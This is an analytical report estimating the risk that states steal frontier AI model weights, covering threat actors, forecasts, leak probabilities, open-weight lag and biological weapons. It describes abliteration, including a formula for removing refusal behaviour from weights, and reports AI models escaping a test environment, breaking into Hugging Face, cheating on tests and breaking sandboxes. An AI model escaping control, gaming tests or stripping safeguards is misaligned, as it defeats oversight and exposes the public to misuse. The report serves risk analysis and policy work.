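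Free models also reduce the gain from a theft. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and their makers release most of them for anyone to download. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that Americans wrongly assume China shares their fixation on having the most advanced model. He thinks China mainly wants as many people as possible to use its models, which are cheap and good enough for many purposes. This is a convincing account of what Chinese companies do, but an intelligence service that wants to find software flaws before its targets repair them may value a six-month lead much more.

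A service that already has secret access to a developer may prefer to keep it, because copying terabytes could give it away. Let the current model be worth 1 to the service and next year's model g. Let k be the chance that the access lasts the year if the service takes nothing, and d the chance that stealing now ends it. Stealing now is the better choice only if

1 > d × k × g

With d = 0.5, k = 0.8 and g = 3, the right-hand side is 1.2, so the service should wait. If the developer announces much stronger security and k falls to 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 and the service should steal immediately. These values are invented, but they suggest that thefts could come in bursts, just before a developer improves its defences or once models stop gaining value so quickly. This is another reason not to infer too much from three years without a known theft. Volt Typhoon's five years of undetected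 access show that Chinese hackers can be this patient, although US agencies think that group was preparing for sabotage.

Fear of retaliation is harder to assess. Penalties for espionage have been mild. After SolarWinds, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions on six technology companies, among other measures. It announced no sanctions on China for the theft of about 21.5 million people's records from the government's personnel office, which came to light in 2015. The Trump administration has since disbanded a task force against technology theft that had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, though the White House says counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025, as Key4biz reports. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important of their proposals.

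The theft of a frontier model might provoke a stronger response than the theft of personnel records did, and China has more to lose than Russia or North Korea because its AI industry still depends on American chips. A state that publishes or sells a stolen model could also expose itself, because a developer can train its model to give a recognisable answer to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on suspicious public models. A state would probably avoid this risk by keeping the model inside an intelligence service.

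### Ranking the states

The ranks below are judgements based on this evidence. A rank of 1 goes to the state that the factor makes most likely to attempt a theft, so for exposure it goes to the state with the least to lose.

| State | Hackers and spies | Motive | Hardware | Exposure | Public evidence of interest in AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Phishing of developers' staff; distillation by companies |
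| Russia | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Use of hosted models; alleged intimidation of a Palantir employee |
| North Korea | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 | False remote workers at technology companies |
| Iran | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Use of hosted models |
| Israel | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5= | None known |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5= | One criminal case with no proven link to a state |

A ranking is easier to defend than a percentage for each country because it needs only comparisons. Suppose China makes two serious attempts a year and Russia makes one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the yearly chances of theft are 10% for China and 5% for Russia. If each attempt has a 30% chance, the yearly chances are 51% and 30%. The percentages change five- or sixfold, but China stays ahead. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies knows which success rate is closer to the truth.

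The ranks can't be added into a total score, because there is no evidence of how much hacking skill makes up for a weak motive. China's first place is the most secure ranking, because it leads on three of the four factors and is the only state here whose hackers have been publicly linked to phishing a frontier developer's staff. Russia probably comes second. A single new case could change the order of the others. For example, North Korea would move up if one of its fake employees were found to have worked near a developer's weights.

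## Polls, prediction markets and scenario forecasts of theft

Over the past few years, small groups of security specialists and online forecasters have estimated the overall chance of theft directly, without first estimating who would try and how often they would succeed. Their figures are the closest thing to published estimates of the yearly risk, but they refer to different events, and several can't be converted into a yearly figure.

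### A vote on whether theft is likely

The most direct poll comes from a security workshop held on 16 November 2024 at FAR.Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. The organisers asked attendees whether they agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030. According to Dean, 21 of the 27 people who answered agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed.

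The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability of theft. Someone who thinks a theft is 55% likely can agree, and so can someone who is certain of it. If agreeing means a chance above 50%, disagreeing means a chance below 50%, and neutral means exactly 50%, the respondents' average estimate could be anything from 46% to 89%.

Most people in the vote agreed, so on this reading the median respondent put the chance above 50%. Spread evenly over the 5.1 years to the start of 2030, that is a yearly chance above 13%. Treating 78% as the probability would give 26% a year.

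The 13% covers theft by any state from any US developer. It corresponds to a rate of 0.135 thefts a year, or 0.027 per developer per year if the rate is split equally among five developers. That is close to the 0.033 estimated from a standard prior and a record with no known thefts, but the match means little because 13% is a minimum and the 0.033 came mostly from the prior. If China accounted for two-thirds of the rate, its yearly chance of a theft would be at least 9%.

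### Spies, detection and the government's response

FAR.Labs held a forecasting session over Zoom on 23 January 2025, and this time the ten participants gave probabilities. None of these was for theft, but some are relevant to other parts of the calculation.

On average, they gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights from the US in 2027. They gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project chose its staff to avoid this. The figure was 32% for a Chinese project of the same size.

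A 51% chance that a group of 200 people includes a spy implies that about one person in 280 (0.36%) is compromised, slightly below the 0.5% Dean assumed. The 51% can't be converted into thefts per year.

The answer about detection is more useful because there is so little public information about secret thefts. However, it covers only the first month and only what the government knows. An intelligence agency might learn of a theft from its sources in Beijing without the company knowing, and might keep it secret to protect those sources. The average is also fragile because it rests on only ten answers. If one participant switched from 10% to 90%, it would rise by eight points, so the poll supports an estimate no more precise than "about half".

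The participants doubted that the government would respond quickly. They gave a 33% chance that it would raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model able to solve every task in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They gave a 41.5% chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028. If they were right, a state that stole one model would often have time to steal the next before security reached SL5.

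### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI might develop over the following years. In the story, China steals Agent-2, the most advanced model of the fictional US company OpenBrain, in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month.

Dean's supplement gives no probability for this theft, so a yearly figure can't be calculated from it. If early 2027 were the date by which a theft becomes as likely as not, the chance would be 29% a year, counting from April 2025 to the end of March 2027. But early 2027 could also be the single most likely time for a theft, or just a time that fitted the plot, and neither implies a 50% chance by then.

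Dean's use of the January poll shows why a scenario makes a poor forecast. He raised the 47% for detection "slightly", and in the story the government finds out in time. He also raised the 41.5% for SL5, and OpenBrain reaches that level around the end of 2027. Dean gave reasons for each adjustment, mainly that AI advances faster and the government gets more involved in the story than the participants may have expected. But a story has to pick one outcome at each step, so something the participants thought slightly less likely than not happens, and the whole sequence is much less likely than any one of its steps.

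We can already check some of the earlier steps. Dean expected the leading US company to be at about level 3 by the end of 2026, slightly above what the scattered evidence suggests for the leading developers. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. There is no public sign of such a merger, and in September US agencies still named six separate companies in their advisory on distillation. A national project would have been an obvious place to send a stolen model. Without one, the Chinese state would have to choose a company to receive the file or keep it inside an intelligence agency, where it would help China's AI industry less.

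The scenario may also contain too few thefts. After China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of its fast outgoing connections, so copying the 10 terabytes of Agent-2's successor would take more than three months, and China does not steal another model. In informal debate, one person who commented on the scenario before its release guessed that China would probably have stolen a later model too, because models are getting smaller and thieves can compress them further. The annual rate of theft reflects this disagreement, but the yearly probability of at least one theft does not, because it treats one theft the same as three.

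### Bets on an announcement

On the website Manifold, people bet on future events with play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The most relevant market, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...*, pays out if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses an attack before 2027 in which it believes the attacker stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. On 9 May 2026 the price was 41%, and 36 people had traded. With 236 days of the year left, this implies a yearly chance of 56%.

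That price looks far too high. It implies 0.82 announced thefts a year, or 0.20 for each of the four companies, which is the upper bound that the clean record gives if every theft becomes known. At that rate, there was only a 13% chance that the market would go about two and a half years without a qualifying announcement, as it had. The much lower rate of 0.033 per developer-year gives a chance of about 8% for the rest of 2026. Traders may have expected a sharp rise in attacks because Anthropic had just restricted a model over its hacking abilities, but the price could also be wrong.

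A small bet can move the Manifold market's price. An automated trader bet 78 mana against a theft announcement and pushed the price from 43.3% to 39.6%, while Manifold offers newcomers 1,000 mana to start trading. The program's estimate was 18%, equivalent to 26% a year. In an earlier comment, apparently by the same program, the estimate was 25% when the price was about 54%. Anyone who believed the 18% estimate could expect a profit of nearly 40% by betting against an announcement at a price of 41%. In a busy market with real money, such a profit would attract more traders, and the gap between the price and the estimate would probably shrink.

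The conversion also depends on the date of the price. If traders had kept assuming the same yearly rate, the price would have fallen to about 10% by mid-November because so little of the year was left. None of the four companies has announced a theft since May, but that barely helps to choose between the estimates, because six months without an announcement had a 65% chance at the market's rate and an 85% chance at the automated trader's.

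On 16 December 2025, a second Manifold market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, gave a 50% chance of this happening to a frontier developer before 2030. This converts to 16% a year, but only three people had traded and Manifold markets start at 50% by default, so the number may reflect almost no opinion.

This market's terms are still a useful model for defining the event. The developer must have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train the stolen model. The thief must take the complete weights, or a version at least 70% of the way through training. A government, the victim, a major security firm or a major news investigation must then name Russian actors specifically, with stricter conditions for the last three. Phrases such as "state-sponsored actors" are not enough. Thefts by skilled Russian criminals also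 count, so even with heavy trading the price would not measure only the chance of theft by the Russian state.

Metaculus, another forecasting site, collects probabilities without betting. Its broadest question on the subject, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab...*, covers any theft or leak before 2030. In December 2024 six people had answered it. The page showed 65%, labelled as a visitor's guess at the crowd's median, and 57%, labelled as the visitor's own forecast, so neither can be treated as the community's view. Even a reliable figure would overstate the chance of theft by a state, because the question covers leaks of any kind, including an employee posting an old model online.

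In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Satter, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027...* is about whether the escaped models took any of OpenAI's weights. By 9 September, 14 forecasters had answered, and they put the chance of confirmation at 7%. This can't be converted to an annual chance of state theft, because it concerns a single past incident in which no state was involved. If the forecasters thought that a real theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed in time, their forecast implies a 14% chance that the models took weights.

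In 2022, 57 people forecast on Metaculus whether a leak or hack would release the weights of OPT-175B by 2023 (*Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, 2022). Meta was sharing that model with selected researchers. The median forecast was 1% and the mean was 3.4%, so a few people must have been much more worried than the rest. No leak happened, but one correct forecast is little evidence of their skill. About two months after the question closed, somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a newer model that Meta had also been giving to researchers. Anyone who had used the 1% as a general rate for Meta's models would have been badly misled.

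### From a theft to an announcement

The polls at FAR.Labs included secret thefts, while the Manifold markets count only thefts that somebody notices, confirms and makes public. The automated trader gave similar reasons for its low estimate, and added that companies have a strong incentive to play down a breach.

Rough numbers for these steps show how far apart the forecasts are. The November vote implies at least 0.135 thefts a year. At that minimum rate, if somebody discovers 47% of thefts (a figure borrowed from the January answer about the government) and the company announces half of those (purely an assumption), there would be 0.032 announced thefts a year. That is a 3% chance of an announced theft in a given year, compared with 56% from the Manifold price. With the same two shares, the Manifold price implies about 3.5 thefts a year from just four companies.

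The gap is partly because the market and the vote covered different events. The market includes thefts by criminals, which the vote did not. It also includes old thefts, as long as they took place after the market opened, and thefts can take a long time to become public. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI was not reported in the news until more than a year later. A mistaken announcement would also count, because the company only has to believe that it has lost the weights. But these differences don't seem large enough to explain the gap between 3% and 56%. Either the people at the workshop thought the chance of theft was far above 50%, or the traders were wrong about announcements. The second explanation is more plausible because the traders had so little mana at stake.

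A well-informed prediction market on whether a theft will be announced would give a lower limit on the chance of theft. The price could be low even if theft were common, because traders might expect companies to miss thefts or keep quiet about them.

### Who takes part

People who attend a workshop on AI security usually already believe the problem is serious. Some of them also know how weak the defences are at companies where they have worked, so their worry may partly reflect real knowledge. An outsider can't tell how much of it does. Even if the 27 people in November 2024 had been a random sample of security professionals, the true share who agreed could be from about 59% to 89%, and that range doesn't account for self-selection.

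Surveys of larger groups have mostly asked about other questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, largely about warfare, policy and the loss of control over AI. A sample of that size reduces random error but doesn't correct for bias in who chose to answer, although the report's foreword presents it as a safeguard against bias in either direction. On theft, the respondents said more about causes than about likelihood. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they expected basic security failures to be the biggest cause of stolen weights and of several other AI dangers. If so, the risk depends heavily on how carefully each company does routine security work, and an industry-wide average may not describe any of them.

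Fifty experts met in Washington in July 2025, partly to discuss how to protect model weights, and broadly agreed that AI had so far changed attackers' methods only incrementally (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). That judgement looks dated after the surge in breaches in October 2026, and the FAR.Labs polls are even older. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the highlights of a survey of AI experts and successful forecasters from May and June 2026. The highlights cover cybercrime losses, catastrophes and government restrictions on new models, but not the theft of weights. Asking a similar panel about theft would produce a better estimate than most of those available now.

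The forecasts also draw on one another, so averaging them would count some opinions twice. Dean used the FAR.Labs polls to build the scenario, and the automated trader on Manifold then cited the scenario, in which China does not succeed until 2027, as a reason to doubt a theft in 2026.

### The yearly figures compared

The table assumes that the risk is constant over each forecast's period. The first row is the closest to the quantity needed for this estimate, because it alone covers theft by any state, whether or not the theft becomes public. However, it gives only a minimum.

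| Forecast | Participants | Event | Stated figure | Type of number | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.Labs vote, November 2024, reported by Dean | 27 | Any state steals frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 agree | Survey answer | Above 13% (median respondent) |
| Manifold, May 2026 | 36 | One of four developers announces a theft by anyone before 2027 | 41% | Market price | 56% |
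| Automated trader on Manifold, by May 2026 | 1 | Same as above | 18% | One trader's judgement | 26% |
| *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, December 2025 | 3 | Public attribution of a theft to Russian actors before 2030 | 50% | Market price, possibly just the starting price | 16% |
| AI 2027, April 2025, explained by Dean | Scenario authors | China steals the best US model in early 2027 | No probability | Authors' judgement | None |
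| Metaculus, December 2024 | 6 | Theft or leak of any frontier developer's weights before 2030 | No usable figure | Group forecast | None |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | 14 | Confirmation before 2027 that OpenAI's escaped agents took its weights | 7% | Group forecast | None (single past incident) |

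## What a state would do with stolen weights, and the chance of a leak

All of these forecasts cover only the theft. How much danger follows depends on what the state does with the weights and on whether anyone else gets them.

### Running a stolen model

A weight file is a set of large tables of numbers. The sizes of the tables reveal much of the architecture, such as the number of layers, but not all of it, so engineers may have to try several versions before the model works. They also need the tokenizer, a list that gives each word or piece of a word its own number, because the model produces nonsense with the wrong one. A thief who reaches the weights may be able to copy the tokenizer and the serving software from the same machines, and free programs for running open-weight models can replace much of what is missing. The engineers can check their work by putting the same questions to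 the stolen copy and to the developer's public service and comparing the answers. A group that already runs large models would probably have the stolen one working within weeks.

The amount of hardware depends mainly on memory. The chips have to hold the weights and also a working record of every task in progress, which grows as the task gets longer. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), has 744 billion parameters, according to a company press release carried by SpaceDaily. At one byte per parameter it fits on one server with eight H200 chips, which have 1,128 GB of memory between them. Suppose that each agent, a session in which the model works through a task by itself, needs 7 GB for its record. Then

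agents per server = (1,128 − 744) ÷ 7 ≈ 54

The chips are fast enough for this. GLM-5 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations, so a token takes about 80 billion operations. Eight H200s working at a tenth of their peak speed could produce roughly 20,000 tokens a second, or 370 for each agent.

| Model size | Chips for one copy | Agents on one copy | Chips for 1,000 agents | Chips for 100,000 agents |
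|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744 GB (GLM-5) | 8 | 54 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 2,800 GB (Kimi K3) | 24 | 83 | 290 | 29,000 |

The 7 GB is an assumption, and the best closed models may be larger than either of these, but the table shows that a team of hackers needs little hardware. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 150 chips cost $6 million and 15,000 cost $600 million. Electricity and upkeep add less than one might expect, judging by the prices of hosted models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that one long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4 has more than a trillion parameters, according to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026), so a large model can be cheap to run.

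China could run the largest of these set-ups. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States. By the same arithmetic as before, Russia's Chervonenkis supercomputer could run about 7,500 agents on a model the size of GLM-5, using 16 of its older chips for each copy of the model. A North Korean team with 40 H200s could run about 270 agents.

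### Removing the safeguards

A thief who copies only the weights leaves the developer's separate filters behind. The copied model will still tend to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove most of that tendency.

One method is abliteration. The thief gives the model many harmful and many harmless requests and records the activity inside it. The average difference between the two sets is a direction, r, that goes with refusing. The thief scales r to length 1 and removes it from every table of weights W that feeds into that activity:

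W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The altered model can barely produce the activity that leads to a refusal, and the thief did not have to train it.

Anthropic tried abliteration on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The refusal rate fell from above 90% to 2% or 3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Several other developers published altered versions within days of the release. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also concluded that people who run open-weight models on their own machines can get around the safeguards. Abliteration should also work on a stolen closed model, since it requires only the weights and the hardware to run them.

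Abliteration can't supply knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data. To add it, the thief has to train the model further, which can make the model much more capable. Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting software flaws. These are Z.ai's own figures, and the company had its own data and methods to work with. A state with similar resources could still turn a stolen model into something more dangerous than the developer's version.

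### Research, military and intelligence use

Selling access to the stolen model would probably not be profitable. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick personal overview of the motives, Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Banerjee also thinks that weights alone reveal little about how the developer made the model, unless the developer trained it on internal documents that the thief can get it to repeat.

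A stolen model could help most with AI research, especially if the thief takes it before its release. Banerjee's example is a model that makes research five times as fast. A state short of chips would gain less, because its experiments would take as long as before. If experiments fill half the time and the model speeds up only the other half,

overall speed = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.7

The state could also use the model to write training data for its own companies, and the developer could not stop this distillation by closing an account. The state would also see the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the chosen words alone. The companies could gain many of the stolen model's abilities without having its weights. If they then released their own models openly, those abilities would spread to everyone even though the stolen weights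 had not leaked.

Military and intelligence services could run the model on isolated networks and give it secrets that they would never send to an American company. They could use it to sort intercepted messages or search for flaws in foreign software. Very few people would need access to the weights, so this use carries the lowest risk of a leak.

### How the file could leak

Suppose that each organisation holding the file has the same yearly chance h of losing it. If n organisations hold it for T years,

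chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − h)^(nT)

If a single intelligence service has a 2% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of a leak over two years is 4%. If five companies hold the weights and each has a 3.5% yearly chance, the chance that at least one leaks them over two years is 30%. These inputs are guesses, but the comparison shows why the number of holders matters more than a modest difference in their security. Domestic companies that get the weights from their own government count here as part of the first thief, because the government can still control what they do with them, while allies and buyers count as separate holders.

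A government that wants its whole AI industry to benefit has a reason to share the stolen weights with its companies, and the leading Chinese companies have not publicly promised to protect unreleased weights to any standard. Sharing would give other states' spies several places to look. (If American spies recovered the model, that would count as a leak but add little danger.) Companies also have many more employees than a small intelligence unit who could copy the weights for money or out of conviction.

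A state is less likely to sell stolen weights than it may seem. Banerjee suggests that another government might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that one is worth that much while free models are only a few months behind. An official who steals the weights from the state could accept a far lower price.

Banerjee also thinks a state would be unlikely to publish the weights, since that would expose the theft and do the state serious diplomatic harm. Activists who believe that all models should be free would be more likely to publish them. A state might still publish a model it could not use on a large scale, to damage the American company that sells it. Russia and North Korea have the least to lose from exposure, so this seems more plausible for them than for China.

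A state's main reason to keep stolen weights secret is that a leak would destroy its advantage. Rival states would get the model, and so would criminals and dissidents at home. An intelligence service that searches for software flaws would also lose the use of some it has found if others used the same model to find and repair them.

Fear of identification is a weaker restraint. The secret phrase that lets a developer recognise its model works best if the model answers it with a fixed string of random words, which no unrelated model would produce by chance. Anthropic researchers reported in January 2024 that hidden behaviours like this could survive ordinary safety training, so a thief could not rely on such training to remove one. If the thief publishes the weights, the developer can compare them with its own, because even a retrained copy stays close to the original. But both tests need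 access to the suspect model, so they can't find a copy on a secret network. They also identify the stolen model and not the thief, so a state that published the weights under a false name could still deny involvement.

### What earlier leaks can teach

LLaMA, which Meta shared with researchers, leaked about a week after its announcement in February 2023, when somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The case shows how quickly model weights can leak once many people have them, and that a leak can't be undone. It is poor evidence about leaks from a spy agency, which would not send the weights to outside researchers.

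In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French developer Mistral on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model, and that the copy carried a watermark, which did not prevent the leak. The case is the best precedent for a leak by an insider at a company that received the file legitimately, though a customer testing an old model had less reason to be careful than a company trusted with a state secret.

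The NSA's loss of its hacking tools is closer to what a state thief would fear. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016, and in April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry that May and in NotPetya that June. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya, which it estimated caused more than $10 billion in damage. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. The case shows that a top intelligence service can lose control of its hacking tools, and that other states may do more harm with them than the people who leaked them.

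The security company Symantec later found that a group linked to China had used versions of some of these NSA tools a year before the leak. It suspected that the group had rebuilt them after seeing them in an attack. Hacking tools run on the victim's machines, where the victim can capture them, while a state can run a stolen model on its own computers. EternalBlue was also small enough to email, unlike a weights file of several terabytes. Microsoft had fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited a month before the tool leaked, so users could protect themselves by updating. No update can disable a leaked model, though better free models can make it less important.

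These cases, like the famous thefts in the history of espionage, are known because the secret got out, so a leak rate calculated from them alone would be far too high. It would leave out cases such as Meta's OPT-175B, which had not leaked by the start of 2023, and the copies of leading closed models that the big cloud companies hold without any known leak.

### A range for the chance of a leak

No one has measured how often stolen model weights leak, because no theft of a frontier model has been confirmed. The figures below are judgements about the chance of a leak within two years of a theft by a state, by any route from insiders to deliberate release.

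| Case | Chance that the state shares the file with companies | Chance of a leak if it does not | Chance of a leak if it does | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 2% | 15% | 5% |
| Central | 30% | 4% | 30% | 12% |
| High | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

In the central case, the chance of a leak is about 12% (0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30%), and three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the state shares the model. Evidence that a state had given a stolen model to several companies should therefore raise the estimate sharply. Russia and North Korea have few companies able to use the file, so if either stole it, sharing would be less likely but deliberate release or sale would be more likely. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

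The range covers both secret and public leaks. A secret sale to one other government would count, although it would give far fewer people access to the model than a link on 4chan would.

### The open-weight lag

A leak adds little harm if anyone can already download an equally good model. AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by matching new open models with older closed models that performed similarly. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it had fewer such simulations. The overall lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025.

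The lag differs between abilities. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to a model from February 2026 and its overall ability to one from December 2025, so the lag was four months in cyber and six months overall. AISI warns that its cyber results provide no evidence about other fields, so they can't be applied to biology.

Estimates also differ for GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models on cyber tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Different dates may explain part of the gap between the estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say Barry's result compares the best open model in late October with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release at the end of August instead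 would give a lag of four to five months, close to CAISI's figure.

The choice of date matters for a leak because the relevant lag is how long the public has to wait for a free model as good as the leaked one, including the gap between one open release and the next. A different lag matters for the thief's own use, because a state may have better models than the public does. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, thinks it quite possible that China has very good models in private, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

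### Whether open models have reached Mythos

In April 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, estimated when an open model would match Claude Mythos Preview. Their average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028.

On one important skill, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview more than three months early. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a browser engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only weeks earlier, the best open model had been much further behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in about 20. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and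 the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with such abilities "have now arrived".

Other tests are less favourable to GLM-5.3. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gave it 13 attacks with many dependent steps, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but the company had first seen this kind of progress from closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. It drew on code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it might do worse on private code it had never seen.

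The forecast has therefore come true for writing exploits, but not clearly for complete attacks. Sentinel also gave a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would score 160 on Epoch's general capability index, roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable. That deadline has not yet passed, and a Chinese model reaching 160 would not settle the question about leaks, because the forecast does not require open weights. Closed models have also improved since, and Bogaart and colleagues report a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

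### How the lag limits the harm from a leak

The time during which a leaked model gives its new owners an advantage is

months of advantage = open-weight lag − age of the model when it leaks

If a state steals a model two months after its release and the file leaks three months later, a four-month lag leaves no advantage and a seven-month lag leaves two months. If the state steals the model three months before release and the file leaks three months later, the advantage lasts the full four or seven months.

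Defenders also need these months as a head start. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before open models caught up. A leak in the first weeks would have let attackers look for the same flaws at the same time.

With a lag of six months, most leaks in the central case would come too late to matter much. If the state steals the model on release day and the risk of a leak is constant, the chance of a leak is 12% over two years but only about 3% in the first six months. A leak in those six months would give an average of three months' advantage. This calculation would understate the risk if leaks tend to happen early, as LLaMA's did, or if the new owners improve the model through further training.

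### If dangerous open releases stop

The lag could become much longer, because the companies that release the best open models may stop releasing dangerous ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Policy analysts had warned in July that China might soon tighten its rules on open models, according to Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026).

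China now seems to be starting to restrict the release of its most capable AI models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship without the weights. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict foreign use of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

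If these limits hold, free models might stay near GLM-5.3's level in hacking while closed models continue to improve. A leaked model would then keep its advantage until it became obsolete for other reasons. Take the central case again and suppose that the model stays useful to attackers for three years after the theft. Leaks spread evenly over the first two years leave an average of 24 months. Multiplying the chance of a leak by the average advantage gives

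with a six-month lag: 0.03 × 3 months = 0.09 months

with no new open rivals: 0.12 × 24 months = 2.88 months

The expected advantage is 32 times as large, although the state is no more likely to lose the file. The three-year useful life is an assumption, but even 18 months would give a result far above the first one.

There are good reasons to doubt that open models would stop improving. The Chinese proposal is only a draft, and it would not bind developers elsewhere. Companies can fail to keep hacking skills out of a model that is good at programming. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected as it extended the model's training. Users could also restore some of what a company removes, since people who hold open weights can train harmful abilities into them (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Xiaojian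 Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material from training a sensible compromise but "not perfect".

A partial stop is therefore more likely than a complete one, and it could lengthen the lag from months to a year or two. If it did, a policy that makes free models safer would also make each stolen model more valuable to the state that holds it and to anyone who gets it from that state.

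## The added risk of biological weapons after a theft

A state that steals a model usually already has trained biologists and laboratories, and may have a weapons programme, so the model would speed up its experts' work. Most people who might receive a leaked copy have none of these resources, and the model would have to take the place of experts. Researchers have published several estimates relevant to a leak, but none for a state's own use.

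### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help people with basic training make known types, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but wants the company to explain what test result would have changed its decision.

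The CB-1 grade partly reflects caution. *AI and Biological Risk* notes that when Anthropic first applied the matching protections, to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said only that it could no longer rule out such help. The company still thinks, though it is uncertain, that a smaller model, Sonnet 5, gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make biological weapons. Anthropic's statement also covers chemical weapons.

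A thief would not get the separate filters. On the public version, Fable 5.2, these filters block most biology research tasks and pass the request to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, and that its decision not to apply CB-2 to the model was much less clear than for earlier models.

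### A model of lone attackers

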